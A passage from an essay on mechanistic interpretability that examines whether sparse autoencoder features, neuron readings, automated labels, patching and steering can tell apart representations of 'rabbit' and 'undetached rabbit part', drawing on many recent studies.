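The researchers found a case of absorption in Gemma 2 2B, a language model from Google. One SAE feature was active on most words beginning with "s" and could easily be mistaken for a feature that tracked that letter. But it was inactive on "short", where a second feature, specific to that word, was active instead. This second feature pointed partly in the "starts with S" direction. Switching it off reduced the model's ability to name the first letter of "short" far more than switching off any other feature did. The effect disappeared if the researchers first removed the part of the feature that lay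 along the "starts with S" direction. So the model was still using the information, but the SAE had included it in a different feature. All of the hundreds of SAEs they tested on language models showed absorption.

Larger SAEs may do better than this suggests. Peng and colleagues prove a version of their recovery principle for parent and child features, and in their tests on word beginnings, places and species, the largest SAEs recovered each level of the hierarchy best. They also found 114,762 parent–child pairs in one SAE with 131,072 features. This seems to conflict with Dorrell, whose optimal dictionaries contain no such pairs, but Dorrell studies the L1 penalty, while Peng and colleagues cap the number of features that can be on at once. The cap doesn't penalize an SAE for using two weaker features instead of one strong one, as long as both fit within the limit.

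Even then, what the SAE recovers is when the parent and child are on, and not necessarily their directions. With p for the parent and c for the child, and any number t ≥ 0,

zₚaₚ + z꜀a꜀ = (zₚ + t·z꜀)aₚ + z꜀(a꜀ − t·aₚ).

The right-hand side gives the child a different direction and raises the parent's strength to compensate. Because the child is never on without the parent, zₚ + t·z꜀ is zero exactly when zₚ is, so each feature is on for the same inputs in both descriptions. We can still use those inputs to tell the labrador feature from the dog feature, because the two are on for different sets of inputs. This would not work for rabbits and undetached rabbit parts, because their features are on for the same set.

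All of this concerns dictionaries at or near the minimum of the loss, which ordinary training may not reach. Lionel Levine's research agenda contains a proof that the best dictionary for two nested components has one feature along the parent and one along the combined direction. It also proposes an experiment to see when trained SAEs merge components in this way and when they recover them. Plascencia (2026) ran part of that experiment in *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*, using 256 known components in a 64-dimensional space. He varied the penalty, the number of features and the share of components in nested pairs, and trained 20 SAEs from different starting points in each of ten settings.

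None of the 200 SAEs recovered all the components, and none merged a pair. A component counted as recovered if it had its own feature with a cosine similarity of at least 0.95, where 1 means the same direction. Of 51,200 possible matches, 215 reached that level. Yet the SAEs reconstructed the activations almost perfectly, by using 12 to 28 times as many features per input as there were active components. Doubling the training time in one setting hardly changed the results. None of a further 3,300 SAEs trained by a more common method recovered all the components or merged a pair either, although a third had too few features to recover them all.

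The SAEs failed just as badly when no components were nested, so nesting does not explain the failure. The cause may be the plain L1 design or the fact that about eight components were on at once. The experiment still shows that low reconstruction error is poor evidence that an SAE has found a network's components. It also shows that a proof about the best possible dictionary may not describe the one that training produces.

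### Different runs, different features

If an SAE revealed a network's own components, two SAEs trained on the same activations should find the same features. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs that differed only in their random seed, the number that fixes the starting weights. When SAEs with 131,000 features were trained on part of the language model Llama 3 8B, only 30% of the features were shared across seeds. They concluded that an SAE's features are a useful way to break up the activations rather than a complete list of what the model uses.

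The share of stable features depends heavily on the SAE's settings, such as how many features it may use per input. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that after training on a billion tokens (words or pieces of words), about 64% of features were stable with a limit of 64 features per input, 56% with a limit of 128, and almost none with a limit of 256.

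Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, found that stable features, those that recur across training runs, account for most of the reconstruction. Unstable features contribute little individually, but together they occupy regions of the activation space that do recur. Different SAEs find the same region but divide it into different features. Two components that always occur together, with strengths that vary independently, could produce this result, since they span a plane in which many pairs of directions would fit the activations almost equally well. Repeated training might then give a researcher good reason to believe the plane is real but no reason to prefer one pair of directions within it.

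Better designs help, though less on real networks than on artificial data. Nelson and colleagues allowed features to have negative strengths, discouraged features that are often on together from pointing in similar directions, and gave the SAE a more powerful way to compute strengths. They measured how much two runs agreed about which features were on, where 1 is complete agreement. On artificial data, the three changes together raised agreement from 0.113 to 0.997. On a small language model, Pythia-160M, a standard SAE scored 0.398, one with all three changes scored 0.375, and one that only allowed negative strengths scored 0.631. They also prove that two SAEs with the same dictionary can disagree about which features an input activates.

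*Understanding AI from the Inside* points to a more drastic remedy: retraining the language model around a fixed SAE so that the model's activations have only one description in terms of the SAE's features. The model keeps most of its ability, but retraining changes the network to fit the SAE, which is a drawback when the question is what the original network represented.

### Reading the neurons directly

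An SAE is a second model with its own objective, so studying the network's neurons directly might avoid the distortions an SAE introduces, and interest in this approach has revived. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) report in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that a language model's computation can be described as sparsely with neurons as with SAE features. Cammarata argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that a network's own mechanisms are its readable building blocks, and that researchers misread much of the early evidence for tangled neurons.

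Part of that evidence was that a single neuron often fires on unrelated inputs. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), based on work done at the AI company Anthropic, looks instead at what each neuron adds to the model's output. One neuron in a Llama model fires both for a password-cracking program called John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel, and in both cases it makes the word "John" more likely. In the sampled cases, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

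Unlike SAE features, neurons are not merged by a sparsity penalty, and they don't depend on the random seed used to train the SAE. In the layer with two units, a researcher who reads the neurons sees (3, 3) for every rabbit, which shows two active neurons where the SAE had one feature.

She still can't conclude that there are two vehicles. A single component of strength 4.24, spread across both neurons, would give the same reading. Shone and Dunlap themselves find that it usually takes changes to many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, so counting active neurons doesn't count the items that carry contents. To find out whether the two neurons work as one vehicle, she would have to learn whether the rest of the network uses them separately.

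The low rate of unrelated concepts doesn't help distinguish rabbits from their parts either, because the two are closely related. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, acknowledge that whether a neuron has one meaning or several can depend on what the observer considers a single concept. A neuron that fires for every rabbit would count as having one meaning whether that meaning was "rabbit" or "undetached rabbit part".

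### Entries without names

Suppose a better method overcame all these obstacles and recovered every component of an image model exactly. Suppose also that two of the features it recovered, 412 and 7,093, were both active on every picture of a rabbit and on no other picture, and that experiments showed the network uses them separately. The answer to the vehicle question would then be that there are two vehicles.

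If one researcher labels feature 412 "rabbits" and feature 7,093 "undetached rabbit parts", and a colleague swaps the labels, the loss is the same for both labelings because it depends only on activations, directions and strengths. The uniqueness theorem can't settle the disagreement either, because it fixes only the directions and strengths. To name a feature, researchers need evidence from outside the dictionary, and they usually begin with the inputs that activate it most strongly.

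## What feature labels establish and what they leave open

An SAE can have more than a hundred thousand features, too many for anyone to inspect by hand, so researchers use one language model to label each feature and another to check the label. Many later studies use or adapt the open-source procedure that Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) published in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*.

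### Writing and scoring a label

Paulo and colleagues ran language models on ten million tokens of text and recorded where each feature was active. For each feature, they gave another language model, the explainer, a few dozen short excerpts that activated the feature, with the active tokens marked and the strength of each activation noted. The explainer looked for a pattern and wrote a short description. Another model, the judge, then used the description to make predictions about other excerpts.

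The simplest choice is to show the explainer the excerpts that activate the feature most strongly, but this can make the label too narrow. Given the top excerpts for one feature in Gemma 2 9B, the explainer described a buffer, something that separates or protects. Given a random sample of active excerpts, it wrote a label that also covered "buff" and "Buffy", and the detection score (explained below) rose from 0.74 to 0.93. The scores could show which label was better because the labels led to different predictions for real texts, such as one that mentions Buffy.

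Researchers use several kinds of score:

- In *detection*, the judge reads the label and some excerpts, and answers for each excerpt whether it activates the feature.
- In *fuzzing*, the researcher marks some words in each excerpt, and the judge answers whether the marked words fit the label.
- In *simulation*, an older method, the judge predicts how strongly the feature responds to each token. The score is the correlation between the predicted and actual strengths.
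- In *intervention scoring*, the researcher changes the feature's strength while the network writes, and measures how much more probable the judge finds the label after reading the resulting text.

Guessing would give a detection score of about 0.5. In one SAE, the median label scored 0.74, while random labels had a median of 0.51.

Recent versions use harder tests. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), two language models write labels and test each other's. Some test excerpts activate a feature with a similar direction but not the labeled feature, which makes it harder for a vague label to score well.

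The test's design can also account for part of a score. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, examined stored fuzzing tests for 500 features of GPT-2 small. Excerpts that did not activate the feature usually had more marked tokens than excerpts that did. A simple rule that ignored the label and used only the number of marks and the number expected on inactive excerpts scored 0.969, while the language-model judges scored 0.838. Chen therefore proposes counting a score as evidence about a label only if it beats every such rule and the score for a label taken from another feature does not.

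Labels still carry information. On excerpts without these clues, one judge's predictions correlated with the actual strengths at 0.331 when it read the right label and at 0.013 when it read a shuffled one. But "rabbit" and "undetached rabbit part" could both pass Chen's test, since either would do much better than a label from an unrelated feature.

### The same predictions, the same score

*Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) gives a formula for the detection score on M test inputs:

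S = (1/M) Σ 1[ŷₘ = yₘ]

Here yₘ is 1 if the feature is active on input m and 0 if it is not, and ŷₘ is the judge's prediction. The term 1[ŷₘ = yₘ] is 1 when the prediction is right and 0 otherwise, so S is the share of correct predictions. The label L affects S only through the predictions, so we can write them as ŷₘ(L).

Suppose the inputs are photographs, and the judge always sees what is in them and understands both labels. A photograph contains a rabbit if and only if it contains an undetached rabbit part, so

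ŷₘ("rabbit") = ŷₘ("undetached rabbit part") for every m.

Every term in the sum is then the same for both labels, and so is S. Any other score that depends only on these predictions and the feature's activations is also the same for both, and "rabbit stage" would get that score too. Harder test pictures don't help, because the correct answer for a hare or a rabbit's foot on a key ring is "no" under all three labels.

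Labels for text features need more care, because a text can mention a rabbit without naming any of its parts. "A rabbit ran past" and "The rabbit's ear twitched" both describe scenes with a rabbit, but only the second names an ear. Detection could therefore separate a feature for texts that name rabbit parts from a feature for texts that mention rabbits at all. Those features would differ in the words they respond to. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) treats the meaning of a label as a set of strings, because strings are all a language model receives. This makes labels easier to test, but a set that contains "rabbit" and "bunny" is the same set whether those words refer to rabbits or to rabbit stages.

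Fuzzing and simulation test labels in more detail, so even a perfect judge could score the two labels differently. In an image version of fuzzing, the researcher might mark a region that shows only an ear. The region contains an undetached rabbit part but no whole rabbit. If the feature is active there, "undetached rabbit part" gets the better score. But a network could represent rabbits with a feature that is active wherever there is good evidence of a rabbit, such as an ear. The better score therefore supports the rabbit-part label only if we assume that a feature is active exactly where the thing it represents is.

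Simulation has a similar problem. A judge might expect a feature for rabbit parts to activate more strongly when more parts are visible. A feature for rabbits could behave the same way, because a rabbit in full view is easier to recognise than one behind a fence.

### Why a real judge may prefer "rabbit"

A language model used as a judge may misapply these labels. "Undetached rabbit part" is rare outside philosophy, so the model might apply it only to close-ups of an ear or a paw and answer "no" for a picture of a whole rabbit on a lawn.

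*Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (Van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, 2026) measured how much rewording a label changes its scores. On the paper's reliability scale, 1 means that all the variation in scores comes from differences between features. Detection scored 0.82 in one model and 0.93 in the other. Fuzzing scored 0.24 and 0.27, so its results depended heavily on the wording. The rewordings were ordinary paraphrases, and a phrase as odd as "undetached rabbit part" might well have a larger effect, even on detection.

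Other scores depend on wording by design. Paulo and colleagues also propose *embedding scoring*, in which a model turns the label and each excerpt into lists of numbers and measures how similar the lists are. Their *surprisal scoring* uses a language model to measure how much more probable an excerpt becomes when the label comes before it. A label that uses the everyday vocabulary of texts about rabbits will probably score better on both.

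To check whether such an advantage is evidence about the feature, take features 412 and 7,093 of the imagined image model, which are both active on exactly the rabbit pictures. Suppose a judge sees 100 photographs, 50 of them with rabbits. With the label "rabbit" it gets all of them right, but with "undetached rabbit part" it wrongly answers "no" for 20 of the rabbit pictures. The labels then score 1.00 and 0.80 for both features, because both are active on the same pictures.

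The judge would therefore prefer "rabbit" for both features even if one of them represented rabbit parts. The difference of 0.20 comes from how the judge understands the two phrases. A different judge might show no difference for the same network and features.

### One label for many features

A single label can also fit many features. McCann (2026), in *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, studied 722 features from two language models. People had labeled these features for an earlier project on how features work together. They used only 235 distinct labels, and 82.1% of the features shared a label with at least one other. The most common label, "plural nouns", belonged to 101 features.

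McCann also measured how far a label narrows down which feature it came from. Picking out one feature from 722 takes about 9.5 bits of information, and a label supplied 6.65 bits on average. The remaining 2.85 bits amount to a choice among about seven features.

The exact figures may be wrong, because McCann describes the data as 470 features from one model and 277 from the other with one duplicate, which does not add up to 722. Some of the repetition may also be harmless, since a network can represent the same thing in several layers. Many features also had notes that made their labels more specific. For example, notes on "plural nouns" features mentioned algebra, scientific writing and certain positions in a sentence. McCann expects labels written by language models to repeat at least as often, but did not test this. They might not, because they are often whole sentences, which are less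 likely to match word for word.

McCann then proves that if two features have the same label and are active on exactly the same test inputs, any detection-style score will be the same for both. The proof takes one step, since the score depends only on the label and on when the feature is active. McCann acknowledges that the premise is strong. Two "plural nouns" features from different layers will rarely be active on exactly the same texts. Features 412 and 7,093, however, satisfy the premise.

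The same reasoning supports a mirror-image proposition about one feature and two labels. This is an inference from McCann's argument, and McCann does not state it:

If a judge makes the same prediction from labels L₁ and L₂ for every test input, then S(f, L₁) = S(f, L₂) for any feature f.

The activations are the same because there is only one feature, and the predictions are the same by assumption, so the two labels must get the same score. For most pairs of labels, assuming identical predictions is also a strong premise. A judge given "rabbits" would make different predictions from one given "small furry animals" if the test included a hamster. But a judge who reasons correctly would make the same predictions from "rabbit" and "undetached rabbit part" on every possible test.

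McCann suggests two remedies for shared labels. One is to divide a label's score by the number of features that have it. This would not help with features 412 and 7,093, because a researcher could give them different labels and neither label would be penalised, whichever feature she gave it to. The other is to test whether a label helps the judge tell inputs that activate only the labelled feature from inputs that activate only a similar one. No input activates just one of features 412 and 7,093, so nobody could run the test on them.

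### Good scores for random networks

A high score does not by itself show that a network has learned something about rabbits. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested this with the Pythia family of language models in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They replaced the trained parameters with random numbers of a similar size, trained SAEs on the resulting activations, and labelled the features in the usual way. In the largest model, with 6.9 billion parameters, fuzzing scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, though the gap was wider in smaller models. Scores were near chance only in a control where each token entered the network as fresh random noise.

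A likely reason is that even a random network preserves much of its input. The word "rabbit" always enters as the same list of numbers, so it leaves a consistent trace in the activations. An SAE can find a feature for that trace, and the explainer can label that feature accurately. The feature carries information about the word, but this is little reason to think that a random network represents rabbits.

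Heap and colleagues found that features in later layers of the trained networks responded to a wider range of tokens than features of the random networks, which mostly responded to one token or a few. The label scores did not reflect this difference.

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the trained network but made parts of the SAE random. In one version, each feature's direction had to stay close to a random starting point. The feature labels in this version had a mean score of 0.88, compared with 0.90 for an ordinary SAE. The high score is less striking because the directions could still move a little and training still determined when each feature would be active. When the researchers fixed the activation patterns at random instead, only about 30% of the features had labels that scored above 0.7.

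Some newer measures do better. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) compares features with people's annotations of images, and several of its scores clearly separate trained SAEs from untrained ones. This is better evidence that the SAEs have learned something in training. But the annotations for rabbits and for undetached rabbit parts would be identical, as they were for the two probes.

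### Labels that miss what a feature does

The labels discussed so far mostly describe when a feature is active, which may not match what it does in the network. Huang and colleagues tested 300 labels that GPT-4 had written for neurons in GPT-2 XL, chosen from those with the highest simulation scores. On average, only 64% of the test strings that fitted a label activated the neuron, and half of the strings that activated the neuron fitted the label. One neuron labelled "days of the week" was active on "Wednesday" but not on "Thursday".

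They then tested whether the neurons had the effects their labels suggested. For example, they took neurons with labels about places, copied their values from a prompt about one country into a prompt about another, and checked whether the model named a different capital. On most tasks, neurons chosen by their labels did no better than neurons chosen at random. Neurons chosen by how well their activity matched the relevant words did much better. So the layer contained neurons with the right effects, but the labels were a poor way to find them.

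That study examined single neurons in an old model, but later work on SAE features has found similar gaps. In *From Input to Output*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) built a system that separately describes which inputs activate a feature and how the feature changes the output. The two descriptions differed in meaning for 70.7% of the features where both were reliable.

Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, prove that observed activations and outputs do not in general determine what an intervention will do. An intervention can push the activations in a direction in which they never vary on ordinary inputs, and two networks that agree on all those inputs could still respond differently to the push. In one example, Gemma 2 9B completes the sentence "In Turkey, people commonly speak". Switching off the feature that an activation-based method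 ranked first barely changed the probability of "Turkish", while switching off the feature ranked 23rd raised it from 0.349 to 0.403.

Features 412 and 7,093 could therefore have different effects despite being active on the same pictures, and a label based only on those pictures would not capture the difference. Intervention scoring accounts for effects, but its scores still depend on the label's wording. If strengthening a feature makes a language model write about rabbits, the judge's choice between "rabbit" and "undetached rabbit part" will depend on how it associates each phrase with such writing.

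### Whether the shorter label should win

Nearly everyone would still label feature 412 "rabbits". One defence is that simpler hypotheses are more likely to be true, and "rabbits" is simpler than "undetached rabbit parts".

Simplicity is often a good guide to choosing a label. If a feature is active on fifty pictures of rabbits, "rabbits" is a better label than a list of the fifty scenes, because it is more likely to predict what the feature will do on the next picture. But this reason for preferring the simpler label applies only when the labels make different predictions. "Rabbit" and "undetached rabbit part" predict that the same pictures will activate the feature, so testing it on new pictures can't show that the shorter label is better.

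Labels are also short because researchers ask for short ones. Paulo and colleagues told the explainer to keep its explanations "short and concise" and not to list possible explanations, so an explainer that followed these instructions would give only one explanation even when several fit equally well. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) sets a limit of 20 words. Since the explainer gets the same instruction for every feature, a label's brevity is not evidence about the feature it describes. Paulo and colleagues say that shorter explanations are generally more useful, but that reason concerns readers, not the features.

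The length of a label also depends on the language. Imagine a language with a short word, "gav", for undetached rabbit parts, in which the only way to say "rabbit" is "whole animal made up of gavs". An explainer writing in that language would label feature 412 "gav", even though the network was the same. In English, length cannot decide between "triangular" and "trilateral", because both have ten letters. Some theories of content favour the more natural of two candidates, but on these theories rabbits are more natural than their undetached parts regardless of which word is shorter.

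Quine's linguist first wrote down "Rabbit", which was a sensible choice for a dictionary. "Rabbits" is a sensible feature label too, because readers understand it at once and make correct predictions from it, while "undetached rabbit parts" would puzzle them. These are good reasons to use the label, but they would be equally good if the feature represented rabbit parts.

An argument from simplicity would be better if the researcher measured simplicity inside the network. Suppose that feature 7,093 depended on feature 412 and a third feature, which was active on close-ups of wheels, handles and paws. This would be some evidence that the network builds feature 7,093 from a simpler representation of rabbits and a more general one of parts, and it would not depend on which language the researcher spoke. To test whether the features are connected like this, she would have to change one of them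 and see what happened to the others.

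## What changing a network's internal activity adds

A researcher can test whether feature 7,093 depends on feature 412 by switching off feature 412 while the network processes a picture of a rabbit and recording what happens to feature 7,093. If feature 7,093 drops to zero, but switching off feature 7,093 leaves feature 412 unchanged, then feature 7,093 depends on feature 412 and not the other way round. Comparing when the two features are on could not have shown this, because they are on for the same pictures.

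Interventions like these are good evidence about how a network's vehicles work. How much evidence they add about content depends largely on where the experimenter gets the values she puts into the network.

### Copying activations from one run to another

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) describes activation patching as three runs of a network. The first is a clean run, here on the rabbit in a field. The second is an altered run, here on the same field without the rabbit. The third repeats the altered run but replaces the activations at one site with those from the clean run. The experimenter then measures how far the output has moved towards the clean output.

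Let m be the network's score for "rabbit" minus its score for "no animal". A common measure is then

recovery = (m(patched) − m(altered)) / (m(clean) − m(altered)).

Suppose m is 5 in the clean run and −3 in the altered run. If patching one layer brings m to 3, the recovery is (3 + 3)/(5 + 3), or 75%. If patching another layer brings m only to −2.6, the recovery is 5%. The percentages for different sites don't have to add up to 100, because two sites may carry the same information.

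The experimenter can also copy activations from the altered run into the clean one. Restoring clean activations in the altered run tests whether a site is sufficient for the output, and putting altered activations into the clean run tests whether it is necessary. If two sites carry the same information, each may be sufficient without being necessary. In both cases, the input that supplies the activations is called the *donor* and the input that receives them is called the *base*.

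An *ablation* removes some activity, for example by setting it to zero or to its average value, and needs no donor. An experimenter can ablate an SAE feature by replacing h with h − fⱼdⱼ. If the output gets worse, the network was relying on that activity in some way, but Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* that this doesn't identify what the activity was for. In their example from neuroscience, briefly silencing one region of a zebra finch's brain disrupts its singing at once, but birds with permanent damage to the region recover their song. The sudden silencing disturbs other circuits that receive signals from the region, so the immediate effect exaggerates what the region itself contributes. Ablating part of a network can also understate that part's contribution, because later parts sometimes compensate for the ablation.

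### Information a network holds but does not use

Patching can show that a network does not use information that a probe can read. Darade and Thorat (2026), in *Represented Is Not Computed*, trained small language-model-style networks on a task with a known solution. Given a number N, a base B and a position D, the network must name the digit in position D when N is written in base B. For N = 255, B = 16 and D = 1, the answer is 15, because 255 = 15 × 16 + 15. In general, the answer is

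⌊N/Bᴰ⌋ mod B,

which means dividing N by Bᴰ, rounding down, and taking the remainder after division by B. This formula suggests that a network might first compute Bᴰ, then the quotient N/Bᴰ, and then the answer.

Three trained networks solved an average of 99.83% of new problems correctly, and linear probes seemed to confirm the suggested steps. At the position where the network reads D, the probes recovered Bᴰ with a score of 1.00 and the quotient with 0.96, where 1 is perfect prediction. From these results alone, a researcher might well conclude that the network computes the quotient there and passes it to the positions that write the answer.

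Darade and Thorat tested this by changing what the answer positions read from the D position. They took the replacement values from a donor problem that differed from the base problem in only one of the three numbers. If the answer positions were reading the quotient, a donor with a different N should have changed the answer, since the quotient depends on N. But when the donor differed only in N or only in B, the networks gave the base problem's answer 100% of the time. When the donor differed only in D, they gave the donor's answer 99.84% of the time. So the answer positions were using this route to get D, even though the activations at its source also carried the quotient.

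The probes had correctly found information in the activations. But probes could also recover much of it from versions of the networks with random starting weights, so some of it was there before training. The experiment shows that the answer positions did not take the quotient from the D position, even though a probe could read it there. It does not show that the networks never divide N by Bᴰ, because Darade and Thorat did not work out how the answer positions combine the three numbers.

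### No donor for rabbits without their parts

Darade and Thorat could separate D from the quotient because they could write two problems with the same D and different quotients. To test in this way whether a network uses one variable rather than another, an experimenter needs a base and a donor that differ in the first variable and agree in the second.

Let R(x) be 1 if scene x contains a rabbit and 0 if it does not, and let P(x) be the same for undetached rabbit parts. She would need two scenes x and x′ with

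R(x) ≠ R(x′) and P(x) = P(x′).

But R(x) = P(x) for every possible scene, so any two scenes that differ in R also differ in P, and no suitable donor exists. This *donor problem* doesn't arise for wolves and snow, because a scene with a wolf on grass and a scene with empty grass differ in whether there is a wolf, but neither has snow.

The donor problem concerns whether rabbits and their parts are present, not how many there are. Two pictures can show the same number of rabbits and different numbers of ears, so donors exist for counts. An experimenter can also still separate vehicles. If a donor picture turns on both feature 412 and feature 7,093, she can copy only feature 412 into the base run. By intervening between two stages of a detector, she can even break a link that holds for every input. But she can't get a value for feature 412 from a scene that contains a rabbit and no rabbit parts.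 If copying feature 412 changes the network's output, she has learned what that feature does, but she still needs an argument that it represents rabbits.

*Steering* avoids the need for a donor. The experimenter chooses a direction v and a strength α, and replaces h with h + αv while the network runs. But she has to get the direction from somewhere. One common choice is the difference between two averages:

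v = (average h for pictures with rabbits) − (average h for pictures without rabbits).

If a colleague sorts the same pictures by whether they contain undetached rabbit parts, she gets the same two groups, and therefore the same averages and the same direction. The "rabbit direction" and the "rabbit-part direction" are one list of numbers, just as the two probes were. A researcher can instead take the direction from an SAE feature that already has a label, but that label was based on the inputs that activate the feature. In either case, steering can show what happens when the network's activations move along v, but the name for v comes from the description used to sort the pictures or from the feature's label.

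### The "rabbit" feature in a poem

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) describe a well-known steering experiment involving rabbits. They studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model that Anthropic released in 2024. They first trained a stand-in for the model that was easier to interpret, with 30 million features, similar to those of an SAE, replacing the neurons. They used the stand-in to form hypotheses about how the model worked, then tested these by intervening on the model itself.

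In one test, researchers asked a language model to complete a rhyming couplet that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features labelled "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. Features for the rhyming sound at the end of the first line had helped activate them. The model was therefore representing possible rhymes before it began the line, although it writes one token at a time and might have looked for a rhyme only when it needed one.

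The researchers then changed these features:

- When they suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model changed the wording in the middle of the line to lead up to "habit" instead.
- They suppressed both "rabbit" and "habit" and added a feature labelled "green", which they had found in another poem. This changed the last word only if they did it at the line break. Steering at the other positions they tried had no effect.
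- They added either the "rabbit" or the "green" feature in a random sample of 25 other poems. In 70% of cases, the line ended in the word they had chosen. After a first line about moonlight, for example, the model wrote "Illuminating the path of a lone white rabbit".

Couplets about moonlight rarely end in "rabbit", so the 70% figure is strong evidence that the feature helps cause a line to end in that word. The changes earlier in the line are evidence that it also affects how the model leads up to that word. The researchers found features for planned words in only about half the poems they examined, so the result is not a general account of how Claude writes poetry. Their stand-in may have missed some features, or the model may not always plan.

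Later studies of other models also found that steering can change a rhyme, but they differ on where it works. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026), steering the larger Qwen-3 models tested at the end of the first line changed both the rhyme and the words leading up to it. In *What's the plan?* (Maar and colleagues, 2026), steering worked in every model tested at the last word of the first line, but only in some at the line break. In one model, patching two attention heads, which move information between positions in the text, recovered most of the effect of steering.

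Results at the line break have been less reliable. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) reports that probes there can predict the coming rhyme in larger models. But when *Planning or Improvisation?* (2026) repeated the steering test on openly available models, steering at the line break never redirected the rhyme. The added word appeared in 1,545 lines, and in 1,540 of them it was the first word, so steering had only changed what the model wrote next. A probe's success at the line break therefore doesn't show that the model uses the information it detects to plan a rhyme.

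The intervention did work in Claude 3.5 Haiku, but it is still unclear what the "rabbit" feature represents. It might represent the animal, the written word "rabbit", or a plan to end the line with that word. The "green" feature was active even on misspellings of "green", which suggests a close connection to the word. But when the "rabbit" feature was added, one of the resulting lines ended in "a timid hare", which suggests that this feature's influence is not limited to a spelling. Some of the candidates are only contingently correlated, so more tests could help decide among them. Lindsey and colleagues themselves call their labels "very rough interpretations".

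More tests of this kind would not show whether the feature represents rabbits, undetached rabbit parts or rabbit stages. A critic who labels the feature "undetached rabbit parts" can also predict that adding it will make the line more likely to end in "rabbit", provided he takes the model's word "rabbit" to refer to undetached rabbit parts. The same is true of "rabbit stages". The model, the steering and the resulting lines are the same under all three labels, so the 70% success rate supports them equally.

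The other words in the lines are better evidence than the success rate, because they show how the feature fits with the model's other states. Rabbits can starve and hop, but their ears can't. This would count against the critic only if he could not reinterpret "starving" and "hop" to match his reading of the feature.

### Matching a network to an algorithm

The poetry experiment tested what one group of features does. To test a whole algorithm, researchers use *interchange interventions*, in which they make the same swap in the algorithm and the network and compare the results.

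Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the capital of the state containing Dallas, and it answered "Austin". The model may first identify the state, Texas, and then look up its capital. If so, replacing its activity for Texas with its activity for California should make it answer with California's capital. The researchers replaced the Texas features with California features taken from a prompt about Oakland, and the model answered "Sacramento". The Oakland prompt can serve as a donor because Oakland and Dallas are in different states, whereas a rabbit and its parts always occur together.

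*Causal abstraction* is a general definition of this kind of match. It requires an algorithm A with a named variable V, a network N, and an *alignment*, which specifies which part of the network's activations corresponds to V. For a base input b and a donor input s:

- A(b; V ← s) is the algorithm's output on b when V has the value it would have on s.
- N(b; V ← s) is the network's output on b when the activations aligned with V have the values they would have on s.

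The algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network under that alignment if the two outputs agree for every pair of inputs. With several variables, they must also agree when the experimenter swaps more than one. Real networks rarely match perfectly, so researchers report the *interchange intervention accuracy*, the share of K tested pairs for which the outputs agree:

IIA = (1/K) Σ 1[N(bₖ; V ← sₖ) = A(bₖ; V ← sₖ)]

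The alignment can use combinations of neurons instead of single neurons. Bau Lab's *Distributed Alignment Search* explains a common method in which a computer searches for a rotation of the activation space that puts V into the first few coordinates, and the experimenter swaps only those coordinates.

*Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) uses an example from school arithmetic. To add 27 and 64, a pupil adds 7 and 4, writes 1 and carries 1 to the tens column, which gives 91. In 18 + 11 = 29, the carry is 0. If the second sum is the donor for the variable "carry", its 0 replaces the 1 in the first sum, and the algorithm's answer to 27 + 64 becomes 81. A network that uses the same algorithm should also answer 81 after the matching swap in its internal activity. If it gave the predicted answer for 90 of 100 such pairs, its interchange accuracy would be 0.90.

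Each of these swaps takes its new value from a run on another input, so the donor problem applies to the whole method. The forum post *A small foundational puzzle for causal theories of mechanistic interpretability* shows what can go wrong in a model with two inputs, x₁ and x₂. x₁ sets an intermediate variable x₃, which sets the output x₅, while x₂ has no effect on the output. Suppose the inputs are always equal, so that only (0, 0) and (1, 1) occur. A proposed explanation that treats x₂ as the cause then passes every test, including tests that set x₃ to a chosen value. It fails on the input (1, 0), where it predicts 0 but the model outputs 1.

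The post argues that the explanation was wrong about the mechanism even for the inputs on which it passed. That seems right, and the experimenter could have found the mistake without a new input by setting x₁ and x₂ separately. She could do the same with a network that had one vehicle for rabbits and another for rabbit parts. But if a network has only one vehicle for both, she has no second variable to set, and no scene could correspond to (1, 0).

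### How many explanations pass the same tests

A high interchange accuracy is often less informative than it seems, because other explanations may score just as well. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a network small enough to search exhaustively. It had two hidden layers of three neurons and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. XOR can be computed from simpler operations in more than one way, including "A or B, but not both" and "A without B, or B without A".

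The researchers first looked for *circuits*, parts of the network that reproduce its behaviour on their own. They found 85 that did so perfectly. On average, each had 535.8 interpretations as a set of logical operations, all consistent with its activations. They also started with two candidate algorithms and looked for places in the network that matched them. They found 159 alignments with perfect interchange accuracy, including some for each algorithm. Even for a single algorithm, the tests did not determine where in the network its variables were. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) makes the same point about the definition, which a network can meet by responding to interventions as an algorithm predicts, without this determining where it represents each variable.

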